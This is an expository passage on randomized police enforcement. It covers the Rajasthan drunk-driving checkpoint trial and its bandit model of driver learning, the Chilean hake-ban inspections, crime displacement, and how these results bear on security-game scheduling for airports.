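Making rotating checkpoints more frequent did not backfire, as increasing inspections may have done in Chile. Accidents at night fell by about 30% with one or two checkpoints a week and by 46% with three, though these estimates are too imprecise to show which frequency worked better. The contrast with Chile fits the evasion explanation, since a drunk driver who meets several checkpoints learns little about how to pass a breath test. The police skipped more than a third of the planned checkpoints, especially at stations assigned three a week.

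### How the drivers learned

Banerjee and colleagues describe the drivers' choices as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who chooses among slot machines with unknown odds and learns only about the machine played. Each evening, a driver who might drink chooses one of the three roads or stays home. The driver has beliefs about whether a crackdown is under way, how long it will last and how often the police check each road, and gets new evidence about a road only by driving on it.

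The researchers fitted the model's parameters to the accidents and arrests in the trial. By their estimates, drivers initially thought a crackdown had about an even chance of ending within three nights, which fits the police's history of brief campaigns. Drivers expected a checkpoint during a crackdown on 14.5% of evenings on the best road, 12% on the second and 6% on the third.

Drivers' estimate of the chance of meeting a checkpoint on the second road was as firm as if they had already driven it on eight nights, so meeting one there would raise it from 12% to 21%. Their estimates for the other two roads were so weak that meeting one checkpoint would make them almost certain of meeting another.

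This helps explain a surprising result from the final check, which every station was supposed to hold on its second-best road. Stations that had used fixed checkpoints caught fewer drunk drivers there than stations without a crackdown, though they should have caught more if the checkpoints had simply pushed drunk drivers onto that road. In the model, drivers who met police on the best road assumed that the second was risky too, so they tried the third road, found no checkpoint and kept using it. The published traffic counts do not include the third road in areas with fixed checkpoints, so this last step depends on the model.

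Banerjee and colleagues then used the model to look for the best way to use 20 checkpoints over 120 days. Given the beliefs they had estimated, the best plan spread the checkpoints over 100 days, with 40% on the best road and 30% on each of the others, which is close to the equal shares used in the trial. The model predicts that this plan would reduce drunk driving by 67%, or by 72% if the campaign is announced beforehand. The prediction falls to 25% when the model allows for the checkpoints that police skip.

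If drivers already had accurate beliefs about police strategy, the best plan would be a 20-day campaign with 90% of checkpoints on the best road. The remaining 10% still matter, because without them drivers would know that the other roads had no checkpoints. The predicted reduction in drunk driving is 97% without an announcement, and an announced campaign is predicted to eliminate it almost regardless of how the police divide the checkpoints. As in a Stackelberg game, the police gain by letting drivers know the probabilities. But these simulations assume conditions far from those of the trial, and the estimate of how much a driver loses by meeting a checkpoint is very imprecise.

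### Displacement and slower adaptation elsewhere

Other studies show that offenders adapt to enforcement, but they do not test how predictable enforcement should be. Banerjee and colleagues cite a trial in Bogotá that increased police patrols on randomly chosen streets. It found suggestive evidence that property crime moved to other streets, but little sign that violent crime did. EGAP's *Hot Spots & Place-Based Policing*, an evidence summary from a research network, also describes a Colombian study in which extra patrols could push crime into surrounding areas. Fixed checkpoints carry the same risk, although an offender who moves to another street has not necessarily learned the patrol schedule.

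Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak cite a case of slower adaptation, an Indian program that penalized nurses for missing work. It worked at first, but health officials undermined it, and within 18 months it had no effect. A month-long trial, like the one in Chile, would be too short to detect adaptation that slow.

### How far the results apply to security games

Neither trial used a schedule computed from a security game. In Chile, the researchers varied inspection days but did not calculate how often to inspect each market. In Rajasthan, the three roads got equal shares of checkpoints, whatever their traffic. The trials therefore support irregular enforcement spread over several places, but they did not test whether equilibrium probabilities work better than equal ones.

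The trials also changed predictability and coverage at the same time, because police who always use the same road are predictable and leave the other roads uncovered. A third group of stations could have checked all three roads in a fixed order, such as the best road on Mondays, the second on Wednesdays and the third on Fridays. Comparing this group with the rotating one would show how much randomness adds beyond the effect of covering several roads. The Chilean trial has a similar problem, because a routine tied to weekdays also concentrated inspections on fewer markets.

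The offenders learned from a few personal encounters and perhaps some gossip, without keeping records or training a model. An attacker with an algorithm would detect a weekly routine sooner but could not predict independent random draws, so random enforcement should have at least as large an advantage against such an attacker. Neither trial tested this theoretical prediction. A patient attacker could also learn how guards search, as the Chilean vendors did, even if the guards come at random.

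Airports also need a different measure of success. A fisheries service benefits if one stall in five stops selling hake, and a police force benefits if a third of night accidents disappear. An airport faces a few attackers, any one of whom may cause a catastrophe, and an average reduction in offending does not show how the most determined offender behaves. Some vendors kept selling hake throughout the ban, and they were the most likely to have learned to hide it.
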